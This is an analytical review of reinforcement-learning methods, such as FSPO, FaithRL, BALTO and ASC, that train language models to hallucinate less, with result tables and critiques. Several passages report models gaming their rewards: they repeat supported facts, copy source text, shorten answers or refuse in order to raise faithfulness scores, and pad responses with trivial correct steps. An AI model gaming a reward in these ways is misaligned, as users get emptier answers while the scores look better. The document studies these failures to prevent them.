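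Some of the gain on biographies may come from refusals. FactScore rose from 0.487 to 0.558, but the share of prompts the model answered fell from 84.1% to 79.1%. If it declined to write about the most obscure people, its average accuracy would rise even if the other biographies were no better. Refusals can't explain the gain on HotpotQA, where the score rose from 0.652 to 0.714 and the model answered every question.

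Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that judges itself might also learn to approve its own errors. Testing with a separate model makes it less likely that this would be mistaken for progress. Using a fixed judge instead of the current model changed the score only slightly but made the biographies much shorter. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, Llama's average FactScore was 0.679, but its biographies contained only 6.8 correct facts on average, compared with 17.3 when it judged itself.

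### The same judgements for responses, sentences and statements

To test the effect of how much text each reward covers, Wen and colleagues compared three versions with the same judging procedure. The first combined all the feedback on a response into a single number, the second gave feedback at the end of each sentence, and the third, the usual version, rewarded single statements.

| Unit of reward | Llama, FactScore | Llama, biographies answered | Qwen, FactScore | Qwen, biographies answered |
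|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.639 | 84.1% | 0.638 | 73.1% |
| Response | 0.647 | 87.9% | 0.651 | 65.4% |
| Sentence | 0.669 | 92.3% | 0.655 | 63.7% |
| Statement | 0.686 | 79.1% | 0.668 | 59.3% |

The average score rises with each finer unit in both models, which is direct evidence that finer rewards help. But the differences are modest, and Wen and colleagues report one score per setting, with no measure of variation between runs. The pattern also doesn't hold in every test. On SQuADv2, Llama scored 0.789 with sentence rewards and 0.786 with statement rewards.

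Refusals also complicate the comparison. The Llama model with sentence rewards answered 92.3% of the biography prompts with a FactScore of 0.520, while the one with statement rewards answered 79.1% with a FactScore of 0.558. A user who wants a biography might prefer the model with sentence rewards.

The value of $\lambda$ may also have disadvantaged the single reward. Wen and colleagues used the same settings in all their experiments, including $\lambda = 0.95$. If the single reward comes at the end of a 200-token response, almost none of it reaches the opening words directly, so the training signal for those words depends on the value model's estimates. A statement reward is at most a few dozen tokens away from the words it concerns. With $\lambda = 1$, the single reward would reach every word undiminished, but with more noise. The experiment shows that finer rewards work better in this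 PPO setup, but part of the improvement may come from their being closer to the relevant words.

### FSPO changes the sign, not the size

Li and Ng set the advantages directly. Their method, FSPO, applies to models that reason before giving a final answer. A classifier called HHEM-2.1 compares each sentence of the reasoning with the evidence and gives it a score of 1, 0 or −1. The reward for the whole response is 1 for a correct final answer, or 0 for a wrong one, plus the average sentence score. GRPO turns this into an advantage $A_i$ for response $i$, and FSPO then adjusts the advantage for the tokens of each sentence:

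$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \begin{cases} |A_i| & \text{if the evidence supports the sentence,} \\ -|A_i| & \text{if the evidence contradicts it,} \\ A_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For example, a response might have four sentences and a wrong final answer. The evidence supports the first and last sentences, contradicts the second, and has no bearing on the third, which is "Wait, let me check." The reward is $0 + (1 - 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.25$. If the rewards in the group have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the advantage is −1.1. GRPO would give every token this advantage, while FSPO gives tokens in the two supported sentences +1.1 and leaves the rest at −1.1.

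The size of the update still comes from the whole response. If the group's mean were 0.3, the advantage would be −0.1, and the contradicted sentence would get only −0.1 even though its error would be just as bad. A supported sentence gets the largest update in responses far from the group's average, whether better or worse.

If the response's reward is exactly average, its advantage is zero and stays zero, so the contradicted sentence gets no penalty. Li and Ng write that checked sentences always have a nonzero advantage, even when the overall answer is wrong, but their formula doesn't guarantee this. For example, one of their theorems considers a model that always writes the same wrong response. All the rewards are then equal, so FSPO changes nothing.

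FSPO also takes only limited account of how a sentence affects later reasoning. If a true sentence leads the reasoning in the wrong direction, FSPO still makes that sentence more likely, even when the answer is wrong as a result. Errors in later sentences affect the sentence's update only through the size of $A_i$.

Li and Ng trained on about 8,000 maths problems without sentence scores and 2,000 questions that came with evidence from Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of correct or truthful answers before and after training.

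| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 65.2 → 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 73.2 → 89.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 77.5 → 86.2 |

The gains are large, but they measure the effect of the whole training, not of the sentence scores alone. The largest gains are on HaluEval-QA, where the model picks the correct one of two given answers and guessing would score 50%. Improvement on this task doesn't necessarily mean that the model's own texts contain fewer unsupported statements.

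The most relevant comparison in the paper is between FSPO and a version of GRPO that uses the same combined reward but does not change the signs. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, FSPO outperformed both this version and GRPO with only the answer reward throughout training, on HaluEval-QA and on maths. Its reasoning also had a higher average factuality score than GRPO's at a similar length. Li and Ng show these results only as curves and only for this model, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

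### FSPO retrained, and agreement between samples

Another group's results suggest that FSPO improves only slightly on plain GRPO. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, retrained both under identical conditions. Averaged over four maths tests and three hallucination tests, FSPO scored 43.9% against GRPO's 43.8% on Qwen3-4B-Base, 43.6% against 43.3% on Llama3-8B-Instruct, and 63.1% against 64.3% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On HaluEval-QA, FSPO beat GRPO by more than three points on both Qwen models but was about one point behind on Llama.

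Hu and colleagues propose a way to score reasoning steps that needs no evidence. They had a large model examine the reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Instruct and found that in about two thirds of the wrong answers, the error concerned a fact that Qwen could state correctly when asked separately. Such an error should appear in some samples but not in others. Their method, SSC-GRPO, therefore has the model compare each step with the other responses in the group and scores the step higher if it is consistent with them. Responses with correct answers count more.

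The scores then slightly adjust the response's advantage. For step $k$ of response $i$, the multiplier is

$$w_{i,k} = \operatorname{clip}\big(1 + 0.05\,\operatorname{sgn}(A_i)\, z_{i,k},\ 0.8,\ 1.2\big),$$

where $z_{i,k}$ is the number of standard deviations by which the step's agreement exceeds the average in its response. If the advantage is +1, a step one standard deviation above average gets 1.05. Unlike FSPO, this method can never reverse the sign, so a false step in a good response still becomes more likely.

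SSC-GRPO beat GRPO by 1.7 to 3.5 points on average, a surprisingly large gain for such small adjustments. But 2.4 of the 3.5 points come from AIME 2025, a test with only 30 problems, where Qwen3-4B-Base solved five more problems with SSC-GRPO (43.3%) than with GRPO (26.7%). On the three hallucination tests, the gains were between 1.3 and 1.6 points for all three models. Agreement between samples also can't reveal an error that the model makes in every sample.

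### FaithRL by Gui and colleagues

Two unrelated methods from 2026 are named FaithRL. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), who developed one of them, object that FSPO also rewards true sentences that contribute nothing to the answer. Their method requires each reasoning step to rely only on the facts needed to answer the question. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct checks the steps against a list of these facts.

The check filters the response's advantage. In the strictest version, which worked best, training raises the probability of only the faithful steps in a good response and lowers the probability of only the unfaithful steps in a bad one. All other steps get an advantage of zero. For responses with an advantage of +1 or −1, the two methods compare as follows.

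| Sentence | FSPO, +1 | FSPO, −1 | Gui and colleagues, +1 | Gui and colleagues, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and needed | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| True but not needed | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| False | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The filter protects good reasoning from undeserved penalties, but it also discards information about whether the reasoning led to a correct answer. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered incorrectly in 27% of the cases where it used all the necessary facts. If every step in one of these incorrect responses is faithful, the filter does not let the reasoning be penalized.

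The method's other reward is for the whole response. Let $x_0$ be the share of questions the model answered correctly before training, and $y_0$ the share it answered wrongly. The reward is $+y_0$ for a correct answer, $-x_0$ for a wrong one and 0 for saying "I don't know" when the documents contain the answer. If they don't, "I don't know" is the correct answer.

On an answerable question, guessing is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds

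$$\frac{x_0}{x_0 + y_0}.$$

The threshold is the untrained model's accuracy on the questions where it didn't wrongly decline to answer. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 54.1% right and 32.8% wrong on MuSiQue, the training dataset, so the threshold would be 62%. Ordinary GRPO gives a reward of 0 for both a wrong answer and a mistaken "I don't know", so it doesn't penalize guessing.

Gui and colleagues tested the models on three sets of questions that require several facts, some with a necessary document removed. The table gives average percentages of correct and hallucinated final answers. TruthRL, a method from 2025, gives the whole response a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a hallucinated one and 0 otherwise.

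| Training | Llama, correct | Llama, hallucinated | Qwen, correct | Qwen, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 30.4 | 67.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO | 80.7 | 16.1 | 82.8 | 14.4 |
| TruthRL | 81.2 | 13.1 | 82.2 | 9.3 |
| FSPO | 73.0 | 11.8 | 66.0 | 18.3 |
| New response reward only | – | – | 79.8 | 8.8 |
| Step filter only | – | – | 77.8 | 12.0 |
| Both | 84.3 | 9.8 | 82.4 | 7.3 |

The full method did best on Llama. On Qwen it had the lowest hallucination rate, and its share of correct answers was almost the same as GRPO's. But most of the reduction in hallucinations came from the reward for the whole response, which alone lowered Qwen's rate from 14.4% to 8.8%. Adding the step filter lowered it to 7.3% and raised correct answers from 79.8% to 82.4%. TruthRL, which has no step scores, had a hallucination rate only two points higher.

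A filter on the reasoning evidently can't make up for a reward that encourages guessing. With the ordinary reward, the filter lowered hallucinations less and reduced correct answers by five points. On the HotpotQA questions that lacked a necessary document, it raised the hallucination rate from 18.4% to 26.9%.

These figures cover only the final answers. The effect on the reasoning was clearer. During Qwen's training, the share of faithful steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while GRPO and TruthRL did not meaningfully improve it. However, the large model that judged these steps had also guided the training. The method also depends on datasets that list the necessary facts, and the additional checks increased computing time by 13.7%.

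### FaithRL by Nie and colleagues

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces the other FaithRL, which is for reasoning models with fewer than two billion parameters. (A different Nie led the study of groups with equal rewards.) Small models often give a faithful answer after unfaithful reasoning. On questions about news articles, 67.4% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B were faithful to the article, but only 6% of its reasoning texts were free of unfaithful sentences. Some of those sentences had little to do with the answer. When only the sentences that most influenced the answer were counted, 39.1% of the reasoning texts were free of unfaithful sentences.

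To find out whether such errors matter, Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the unfaithful sentences. The model answered 59.5% of them unfaithfully. This rate overstates the risk, because GPT-5.2 wrote five questions for each case and the researchers kept the one that caused the most errors. Still, it shows that an error that did no harm to one answer can make another unfaithful.

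When the final answer is correct, their method gives each faithful sentence +1 and each unfaithful one −1, before further penalties. If the answer is wrong, every token of the reasoning gets −1. A token's advantage is its score minus the average score of all tokens in the group.

Suppose a group has eight responses with 100 tokens of reasoning each, and four of the answers are correct. In the responses with correct answers, 300 tokens are in faithful sentences and 100 are in unfaithful ones. Leaving the final answers aside, the average score is $(300 - 500)/800 = -0.25$. Tokens in faithful sentences that led to a correct answer get an advantage of +1.25, and all other tokens get −0.75. A faithful sentence before a wrong answer thus gets the same penalty as an unfaithful one. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the group provides no training signal about its sentences.

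The method also gets information from truncated resampling. When HHEM-2.1 finds an unfaithful sentence, the method cuts the response just before that sentence, and the model writes a new continuation. The old and new responses share a beginning but have different rewards, $R$ and $R'$. The shared beginning gets their average, $(R + R')/2$. Relative to that average, the old continuation gets $-(R' - R)/2$ and the new one gets $+(R' - R)/2$. If the old response earned −1 and the new one +1, the beginning gets zero and the continuations get −1 and +1.

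This also handles the birth-year example. If "He was born in 1992" is unfaithful, the model starts the sentence again and may write "He was a track cyclist". The comparison then favors the new sentence over the whole old one, so it counts against the choice of "born" as well as the year. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the new response received a higher reward than the old one in 83% of cases, although 61% of the new responses still contained an unfaithful sentence, compared with 88% of the old ones. SENTINEL applies the same idea to image captions.

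The table gives averages over five sets of questions. A larger model judged whether each answer was faithful to the source. Accuracy is the overlap between the answer and the reference answer.

| Training | DeepSeek 1.5B, faithful | DeepSeek 1.5B, accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B, faithful | Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 44.9 | 90.1 | 69.3 |
| GRPO | 77.3 | 38.7 | 81.8 | 69.9 |
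| FSPO | 69.5 | 54.2 | 90.2 | 69.5 |
| Nie and colleagues | 79.8 | 62.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |

The new method did best on both models. Rewarding only correct answers with GRPO made Qwen3-1.7B's answers less faithful than before training. In the DeepSeek model, GRPO made the answers more faithful but the reasoning less so.

The sentence scores probably weren't the main reason for the success. Without resampling, the DeepSeek model's share of faithful answers was only 67.2%, about the same as before training and ten points lower than with GRPO, although its accuracy was much higher than with GRPO (54.3% against 38.7%). Nie and colleagues didn't test resampling without the sentence scores. Their results therefore support comparing alternative continuations more strongly than scoring sentences.

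### True sentences that add nothing

Rewarding each supported sentence encourages repetition, because a repeated fact passes the check again. Nie and colleagues observed this form of reward hacking during training. They asked which of two films, *Wild City* and *Codine*, had the director who was born earlier. In its reasoning, the model gave both birth years, 1955 for Ringo Lam and 1921 for Henri Colpi, but repeatedly stated which director had made which film instead of comparing the years.

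FSPO averages its sentence scores over the response, so a longer response gets no extra reward, although each supported sentence still gets a positive advantage. RLFH gives a smaller reward for each additional statement in a sentence and also rates how useful each statement is. Gui and colleagues accept only steps that rely on necessary facts, but a model could still repeat such steps.

Nie and colleagues added a penalty for repetition. For each sentence, the method finds the most similar earlier one. If the similarity exceeds 0.9 and the new sentence is faithful, its score is reduced by 0.2 for the first repetition of that earlier sentence, 0.4 for the second and so on, but not below zero. The penalty applied to 15.5% of cases for the DeepSeek model and about 10% for Qwen3-1.7B. Another penalty discourages repeating exact word sequences.

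Because of the limit of zero, a sentence that the model has repeated many times can still get a positive advantage. In the example with an average score of −0.25, its score of zero gives it an advantage of +0.25, unless the penalty for exact repetition lowers the score further. Removing the penalty for similar sentences reduced the DeepSeek model's share of faithful answers from 79.8% to 77.9% and its accuracy from 62.3% to 61.1%. These differences are small, given that results varied by about one point between runs. Removing the penalty for exact repetition had a larger effect, reducing the two figures to 74.1% and 54.7%.

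## Rewards for single words balanced within each response

Even with accurate labels, a training method still needs a rule for how much to reward or penalize each word. If it only penalizes unsupported words, a model can raise its score by writing less. Adding a fixed bonus for every supported word lets the model raise its score with safe facts that nobody asked for. BALTO, the token-level method by Li and colleagues, sets the bonus so that it cancels the penalties within each response. Their experiments compare this rule directly with rewards for whole responses.

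### Why penalties shorten texts and bonuses pad them

Suppose a model answers a question about a company's revenue. At some point it writes the right figure with probability 0.5, a wrong one with probability 0.3, and leaves the figure out with probability 0.2. On average, a policy gradient update changes each option's logit in proportion to $p\,(A - \bar{A})$, where $p$ is the option's probability, $A$ is its advantage and $\bar{A}$ is the average advantage over the three options.

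| Option | Probability | Change with penalty only | Change with a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right figure | 0.5 | +0.15 | +0.40 |
| Wrong figure | 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| No figure | 0.2 | +0.06 | −0.04 |

With penalties alone, giving the right figure and leaving it out both have an advantage of zero. Both become more likely, and whichever was already more likely gains more. A model that rarely gives the right figure will therefore learn mainly to leave figures out.

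A bonus of 1 for the right figure makes the model less likely to omit it. But the same bonus applies at the end of an answer, where the model can either stop and earn nothing or add another supported claim and earn 1 for every word. Adding a claim therefore always earns more, whether or not the claim is useful.

Rewards for whole answers can cause the same problems. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with GRPO on several such rewards. The simplest reward was 1 if every sentence had support and 0 otherwise. To measure content, they had language models list the key points a good answer to each question should cover.

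| Reward | Qwen3-4B: fully supported, key points covered, claims | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: the same |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 21.4%, 45.9%, 16.0 | 20.6%, 36.4%, 19.4 |
| Support | 41.2%, 33.4%, 11.7 | 51.2%, 16.3%, 8.6 |
| Support, number of supported sentences, preference | 30.8%, 41.8%, 19.9 | 49.6%, 22.3%, 8.9 |
| Support, key points, preference | 27.3%, 49.9%, 24.9 | 38.2%, 46.1%, 17.8 |
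| Key points | 9.7%, 54.6%, 36.0 | 14.9%, 52.8%, 34.5 |

Rewarding the models only for support cut the number of claims by about a quarter in one model and by more than half in the other. Adding a reward term for the number of supported sentences raised Qwen's claim count above its original level, but its answers still covered fewer key points than before training. The number of claims is therefore a poor measure of useful content.

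Another remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty for each claim. *Think Through Uncertainty*, a 2026 paper on long answers, uses the reward $\sum_k (z_k - \epsilon)$, where $z_k$ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one. A claim then raises the expected reward only if its chance of being correct exceeds $\epsilon$. Without the penalty, adding a wild guess could never lower the reward. *SARGO* (2026), a method for describing images, instead rewards a response for mentioning as many objects as the untrained model did, and penalizes losses more heavily than it rewards equal gains.

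Penalties can also lead models to pad their responses. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, trained models on maths problems with a reward for the final answer and a penalty on the tokens of wrong steps. When the penalty was too large, responses grew longer and the average reward per token rose, but fewer final answers were correct. The models had learned to write many simple, correct steps. A likely reason is that when a method compares each token's reward with an average, tokens without a penalty score above average and so in effect receive a bonus.

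### How BALTO sets the bonus

Let $N^-$ be the number of unsupported tokens in a response and $N^+$ the number of tokens in supported claims. If both are above zero, BALTO's advantages are

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if token } t \text{ is unsupported,} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a supported claim,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In a response of 200 tokens, with 5 unsupported tokens and 50 in supported claims, each unsupported token gets −1, each supported token gets +0.1, and the remaining 145 get zero. The penalties add up to −5 and the bonuses to +5. If the model pads the response with 20 more supported tokens, each bonus falls to about +0.07 and the bonuses still add up to +5.

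In a fully faithful response, every advantage is zero. Li and colleagues chose this so that the model wouldn't gain by adding safe claims to an answer that is already correct. If a response has errors but no supported claims, only the penalties apply.

For each prompt, the model generates eight responses. BALTO then makes the same kind of clipped update as GRPO, but averages first over only the factual tokens in each response (55 in the example), then over the eight responses. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't compare the responses with each other, so a group in which every response contains an error still provides a signal.

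The rewards move probability between the possible words at one position, so Li and colleagues' description of the effect as moving probability from hallucinated to faithful content is only loosely true. Making a supported word more likely at position 30 takes probability from the other words that could have appeared there, not from a wrong word at position 60. Rewards that sum to zero over a response therefore guarantee little by themselves. The effect depends on how large the bonus is compared with the advantage of stopping or leaving something out. In the revenue example, a bonus of 0.1 would still make the omission more likely, raising its logit by 0.05 instead of 0.06. At the end of an answer, though, even a small bonus favors continuing over stopping.

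Oddly, the rule also gives a correct sentence a larger bonus in a worse response. The bonus in the example would rise to +0.4 if the response had 20 unsupported tokens instead of 5, and it would be zero if the response had none.

### BALTO against rewards for whole responses

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on FinLLM-Eval, RAGTruth and ConFiQA. Questions in ConFiQA come with documents that contain deliberately altered facts, and the model should follow the documents rather than its memory.

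They compared BALTO with two versions of GRPO. The binary version gives a response a reward of 1 if it contains no hallucination and 0 otherwise, and the graded version uses the share of its claims that are correct as the reward. Their version of FSPO starts from the graded reward and reverses the sign of the advantage for individual claims instead of sentences, as the original does. All four methods used the same verifier. For the 8B model, they also tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers that the verifier had corrected, and DPO on pairs of corrected and original answers.

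Each cell below gives faithfulness, informativeness and Q-Score in percent, defined as in the label-noise test. Faithfulness is the share of responses without a hallucinated claim, informativeness is the share with at least as many claims as the untrained model's response, and Q-Score is the product of the two.

| Model and training | FinLLM-Eval | RAGTruth | ConFiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, none | 34.6 / – / 34.6 | 40.4 / – / 40.4 | 68.2 / – / 68.2 |
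| 8B, SFT | 48.1 / 70.7 / 34.0 | 56.2 / 66.7 / 37.5 | 71.2 / 68.0 / 48.4 |
| 8B, DPO | 41.4 / 60.2 / 24.9 | 52.4 / 11.6 / 6.1 | 72.8 / 84.0 / 61.2 |
| 8B, binary GRPO | 90.2 / 39.1 / 35.3 | 89.8 / 55.6 / 49.9 | 92.8 / 93.5 / 86.8 |
| 8B, graded GRPO | 91.7 / 51.1 / 46.9 | 92.0 / 73.8 / 67.9 | 94.5 / 95.2 / 90.0 |
| 8B, FSPO | 59.4 / 82.0 / 48.7 | 73.1 / 84.9 / 62.1 | 94.8 / 97.3 / 92.2 |
| 8B, BALTO | 92.5 / 57.9 / 53.6 | 98.4 / 71.1 / 70.0 | 97.5 / 96.2 / 93.8 |
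| 4B, none | 57.1 / – / 57.1 | 62.2 / – / 62.2 | 80.3 / – / 80.3 |
| 4B, binary GRPO | 82.0 / 23.3 / 19.1 | 89.8 / 21.3 / 19.1 | 97.8 / 96.3 / 94.2 |
| 4B, graded GRPO | 78.2 / 43.6 / 34.1 | 93.1 / 50.9 / 47.4 | 88.0 / 92.8 / 81.7 |
| 4B, FSPO | 77.4 / 42.9 / 33.2 | 87.3 / 57.3 / 50.0 | 95.8 / 98.5 / 94.4 |
| 4B, BALTO | 88.7 / 42.1 / 37.3 | 94.0 / 56.7 / 53.3 | 99.0 / 96.2 / 95.2 |

BALTO had the highest faithfulness in all six settings and the highest Q-Score of any trained model. The same was true with Llama-3.1-8B on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, although BALTO's lead in Q-Score on FinLLM-Eval was small (48.4% against 47.3% for both graded GRPO and FSPO).

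However, the instance-level rewards also removed most of the hallucinations. On FinLLM-Eval, the binary reward raised the 8B model's faithfulness from 34.6% to 90.2%, and the graded one raised it to 91.7%, compared with 92.5% for BALTO. Li and colleagues had found that only 2.77% of tokens in this dataset were hallucinated, so a single reward per response should have worked badly there if it really lost the signal. Across the six settings, the better of the two instance-level rewards achieved between 79% and 99% of BALTO's gain in faithfulness.

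All the faithfulness and informativeness figures for FinLLM-Eval in the table are multiples of 1/133, which suggests there were 133 test questions. If so, BALTO's lead over graded GRPO in the 8B model's faithfulness is a single answer. Its lead in informativeness is 9 answers over graded GRPO, which could be chance, and 25 over binary GRPO, which is unlikely to be. BALTO's advantage on this dataset is therefore more in how much content it keeps than in faithfulness. On RAGTruth, however, the 8B model kept slightly more content with graded GRPO (73.8% against 71.1%).

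DPO performed poorly even though its training pairs contained precise information about the errors. The verifier corrected each answer with as few changes as possible, so the two answers in a pair differed mainly in the wrong words. DPO raised faithfulness on FinLLM-Eval by only seven points, much less than either GRPO reward, though neither GRPO reward included information about where the errors were. GRPO's advantage may come from training on fresh samples from the current model.

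### What the Q-Score measures

The untrained 4B model has a higher Q-Score than every trained version on RAGTruth (62.2% against 53.3% for BALTO) and on FinLLM-Eval (57.1% against 37.3%). Taken at face value, these scores mean that training made the model worse on both datasets.

Part of this comes from the definition, which gives the untrained model's answers 100% because they are the standard for informativeness. If the untrained model answered each question again and the number of claims varied at random, the new answer would contain at least as many claims as the old one only somewhat more than half the time. Its Q-Score would therefore be far below 100%, although the model hadn't changed. BALTO's 57.9% with the 8B model on FinLLM-Eval is thus compatible with almost no loss of content on average. The 42.1% with the 4B model suggests shorter answers, and the 23.3% for binary GRPO almost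 certainly reflects them.

Informativeness counts false claims as well as true ones, so an answer that drops its only false claim and keeps all the true ones fails the test unless it adds another claim. Padding answers with irrelevant facts lets a model pass. The results on key points showed that the number of claims can rise while useful content falls.

### Measures that don't use the training verifier

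The verifier that labelled the training responses, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, also calculated faithfulness and informativeness, and therefore the Q-Score. All the reinforcement learning methods used this verifier, but BALTO received more detailed information from it, including which words were wrong, so it may have adapted more closely to the verifier's mistakes.

Two other measures don't depend on the verifier. One is accuracy on ConFiQA, which a program calculates by matching answers. It equals $(P_c - P_o + 100)/2$, where $P_c$ is the percentage of responses that give the document's answer and $P_o$ is the percentage that give the original answer from before the facts were altered. For the other, a separate judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, compared each pair of answers in both orders. The last four columns show how often it preferred each method's answer to BALTO's.

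| Training | ConFiQA accuracy, 8B | ConFiQA accuracy, 4B | RAGTruth, 8B | RAGTruth, 4B | FinLLM-Eval, 8B | FinLLM-Eval, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 36.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Binary GRPO | 73.8 | 36.2 | 45.1% | 39.8% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| Graded GRPO | 74.4 | 37.8 | 37.2% | 35.2% | 37.2% | 57.7% |
| FSPO | 66.4 | 36.3 | 34.2% | 22.7% | 46.6% | 42.5% |
| BALTO | 80.2 | 38.6 | – | – | – | – |

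These results mostly favor BALTO as well. Its lead of almost six points in the 8B model's accuracy is the best evidence that the improvement isn't just an adaptation to the verifier. On MT-RAG, a set of conversations with retrieved documents, BALTO's answers also overlapped most with the reference answers, with a ROUGE-L of 28.4, compared with 26.3 for graded GRPO and 23.6 for the untrained model.

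The 4B model's accuracy is harder to reconcile with the verifier's figures. Every version scores below 40, and a score below 50 means the model gave the original answer more often than the document's. Yet the verifier classified 99% of the BALTO model's responses as faithful to the documents. Such a large disagreement is a reason to doubt the near-perfect scores, although text matching can misclassify a response that mentions both answers.

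The judge preferred graded GRPO to BALTO in 57.7% of the FinLLM-Eval comparisons for the 4B model. With about 133 pairs, this result could be due to chance, and so could BALTO's narrower wins on the same dataset. Under the formula, the other method wins a comparison only when the judge prefers its answer, so ties appear to count in BALTO's favor.

The shared verifier matters most when Li and colleagues compare the trained 8B model with much larger ones. On RAGTruth, the 8B model scores 98.4% for faithfulness, against 96.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. About a fifth of the hallucinations the verifier flags are false alarms, and only the 8B model was trained to avoid them. Claude still scores higher on FinLLM-Eval, at 96.8%.

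### Changing the bonus

Li and colleagues tested the balance by training the 8B model with different bonuses for the supported tokens. The cells again show faithfulness, informativeness and Q-Score.

| Bonus per supported token | FinLLM-Eval | RAGTruth | ConFiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 / 36.1 / 28.2 | 86.0 / 64.0 / 55.0 | 91.3 / 92.2 / 84.2 |
| Half of $N^-/N^+$ | 87.5 / 43.4 / 38.0 | – | – |
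| $N^-/N^+$ (BALTO) | 92.5 / 57.9 / 53.6 | 98.4 / 71.1 / 70.0 | 97.5 / 96.2 / 93.8 |
| Twice $N^-/N^+$ | 90.2 / 54.1 / 48.8 | – | – |
| 0.3 | 40.6 / 62.4 / 25.3 | 56.0 / 81.3 / 45.5 | 84.0 / 93.2 / 78.3 |
| 1 | 49.6 / 77.4 / 38.4 | 72.2 / 89.8 / 64.8 | 76.3 / 90.2 / 68.8 |

Both biases appeared on FinLLM-Eval. Without a bonus, 36.1% of responses contained as many claims as the untrained model's. With a bonus of 1, this rose to 77.4%, but half of the responses still contained a hallucination. In a response with 11 unsupported tokens and 200 tokens in supported claims, BALTO's bonus would be 0.055 per token, so the penalties and bonuses would each total 11. With a bonus of 1 per token, the bonuses would total 200 and far outweigh the penalties.

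A fixed bonus of 0.3 led to lower faithfulness than a bonus of 1 on both RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, although a smaller bonus should do less damage. Li and colleagues don't explain this. They report one figure per setting, so the difference could be variation between training runs.

The bonus doesn't need to balance the penalties exactly. Doubling it lowered faithfulness on FinLLM-Eval by the equivalent of three answers and informativeness by five, but both drops are well within the range expected by chance. Halving it did more harm, mostly to informativeness.

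These tests also show that word-level advantages can be worse than one number per response, and that BALTO's lead depends on both a suitable bonus and accurate word labels. On FinLLM-Eval, penalties without a bonus gave 78.2% faithfulness and fixed bonuses gave less than 50%, while both versions of GRPO exceeded 90%. The version of BALTO that penalized whole claims had a Q-Score of 38.6%, below the 46.9% of graded GRPO.

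The comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of scoring single words, because BALTO also ignores all tokens outside factual claims, gives no signal for perfect responses, and doesn't compare the responses in a group. Li and colleagues didn't test these changes separately.

### Smaller gradients

On RAGTruth, BALTO's gradient norm averaged 0.020, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for the other reinforcement learning methods. Li and colleagues regard the smaller norm as evidence of more stable training, which their theorem on variance predicts.

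But a smaller gradient, like the smaller variance in that theorem, isn't necessarily better. BALTO gives most tokens an advantage of zero and most of the rest a very small one, so we should expect small gradients. Faithful responses contribute nothing to the gradient, and toward the end of training almost every response on RAGTruth was faithful.

The training curves are more informative, because they show BALTO reaching high faithfulness in fewer steps than GRPO. It also changed fewer of the model's parameters, about 12% by the time it reached 98% faithfulness, compared with about 17% for binary GRPO at 93%. Li and colleagues suggest that changing fewer parameters lowers the risk of damaging the model's other abilities, but they didn't test those abilities.

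### Copying, and credit balanced across a group

BALTO's labels treat a claim copied from the source like any other supported claim. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) show in *Copying Is Not Grounding* that a model can exploit this kind of reward. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO to maximize the share of supported sentences in its answers. On the ASQA dataset, that share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%. But the answers shrank from 74 words to 14, the share of copied words rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and fewer answers contained the expected facts. When the researchers added a penalty for copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

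Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC) scores individual sentences. A sentence earns credit only if the sources support it, it isn't mostly copied, and it adds something to the question. ASC then subtracts the average credit of all sentences in the group of eight answers from each sentence's credit and divides by the standard deviation. The sentence advantages therefore sum to zero over the whole group, whereas BALTO's token advantages sum to zero within each response. With ASC, an answer containing only good sentences has a positive total whenever other answers in the group contain worse ones, while BALTO would give it no reward.

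One of their tests keeps the sentence credits the same and changes only where they apply. In the version with one advantage per answer, all the sentences of an answer share that advantage. The table gives averages over five datasets for Qwen3.5-9B. A language model not used in training judged the errors, and the figures for errors and supported sentences exclude copied text.

| Training | Unsupported sentences | Supported sentences per answer | Copied words |
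|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% |
| Sentence reward for support only | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% |
| ASC credits, one advantage per answer | 4.0% | 3.3 | 25.1% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% |

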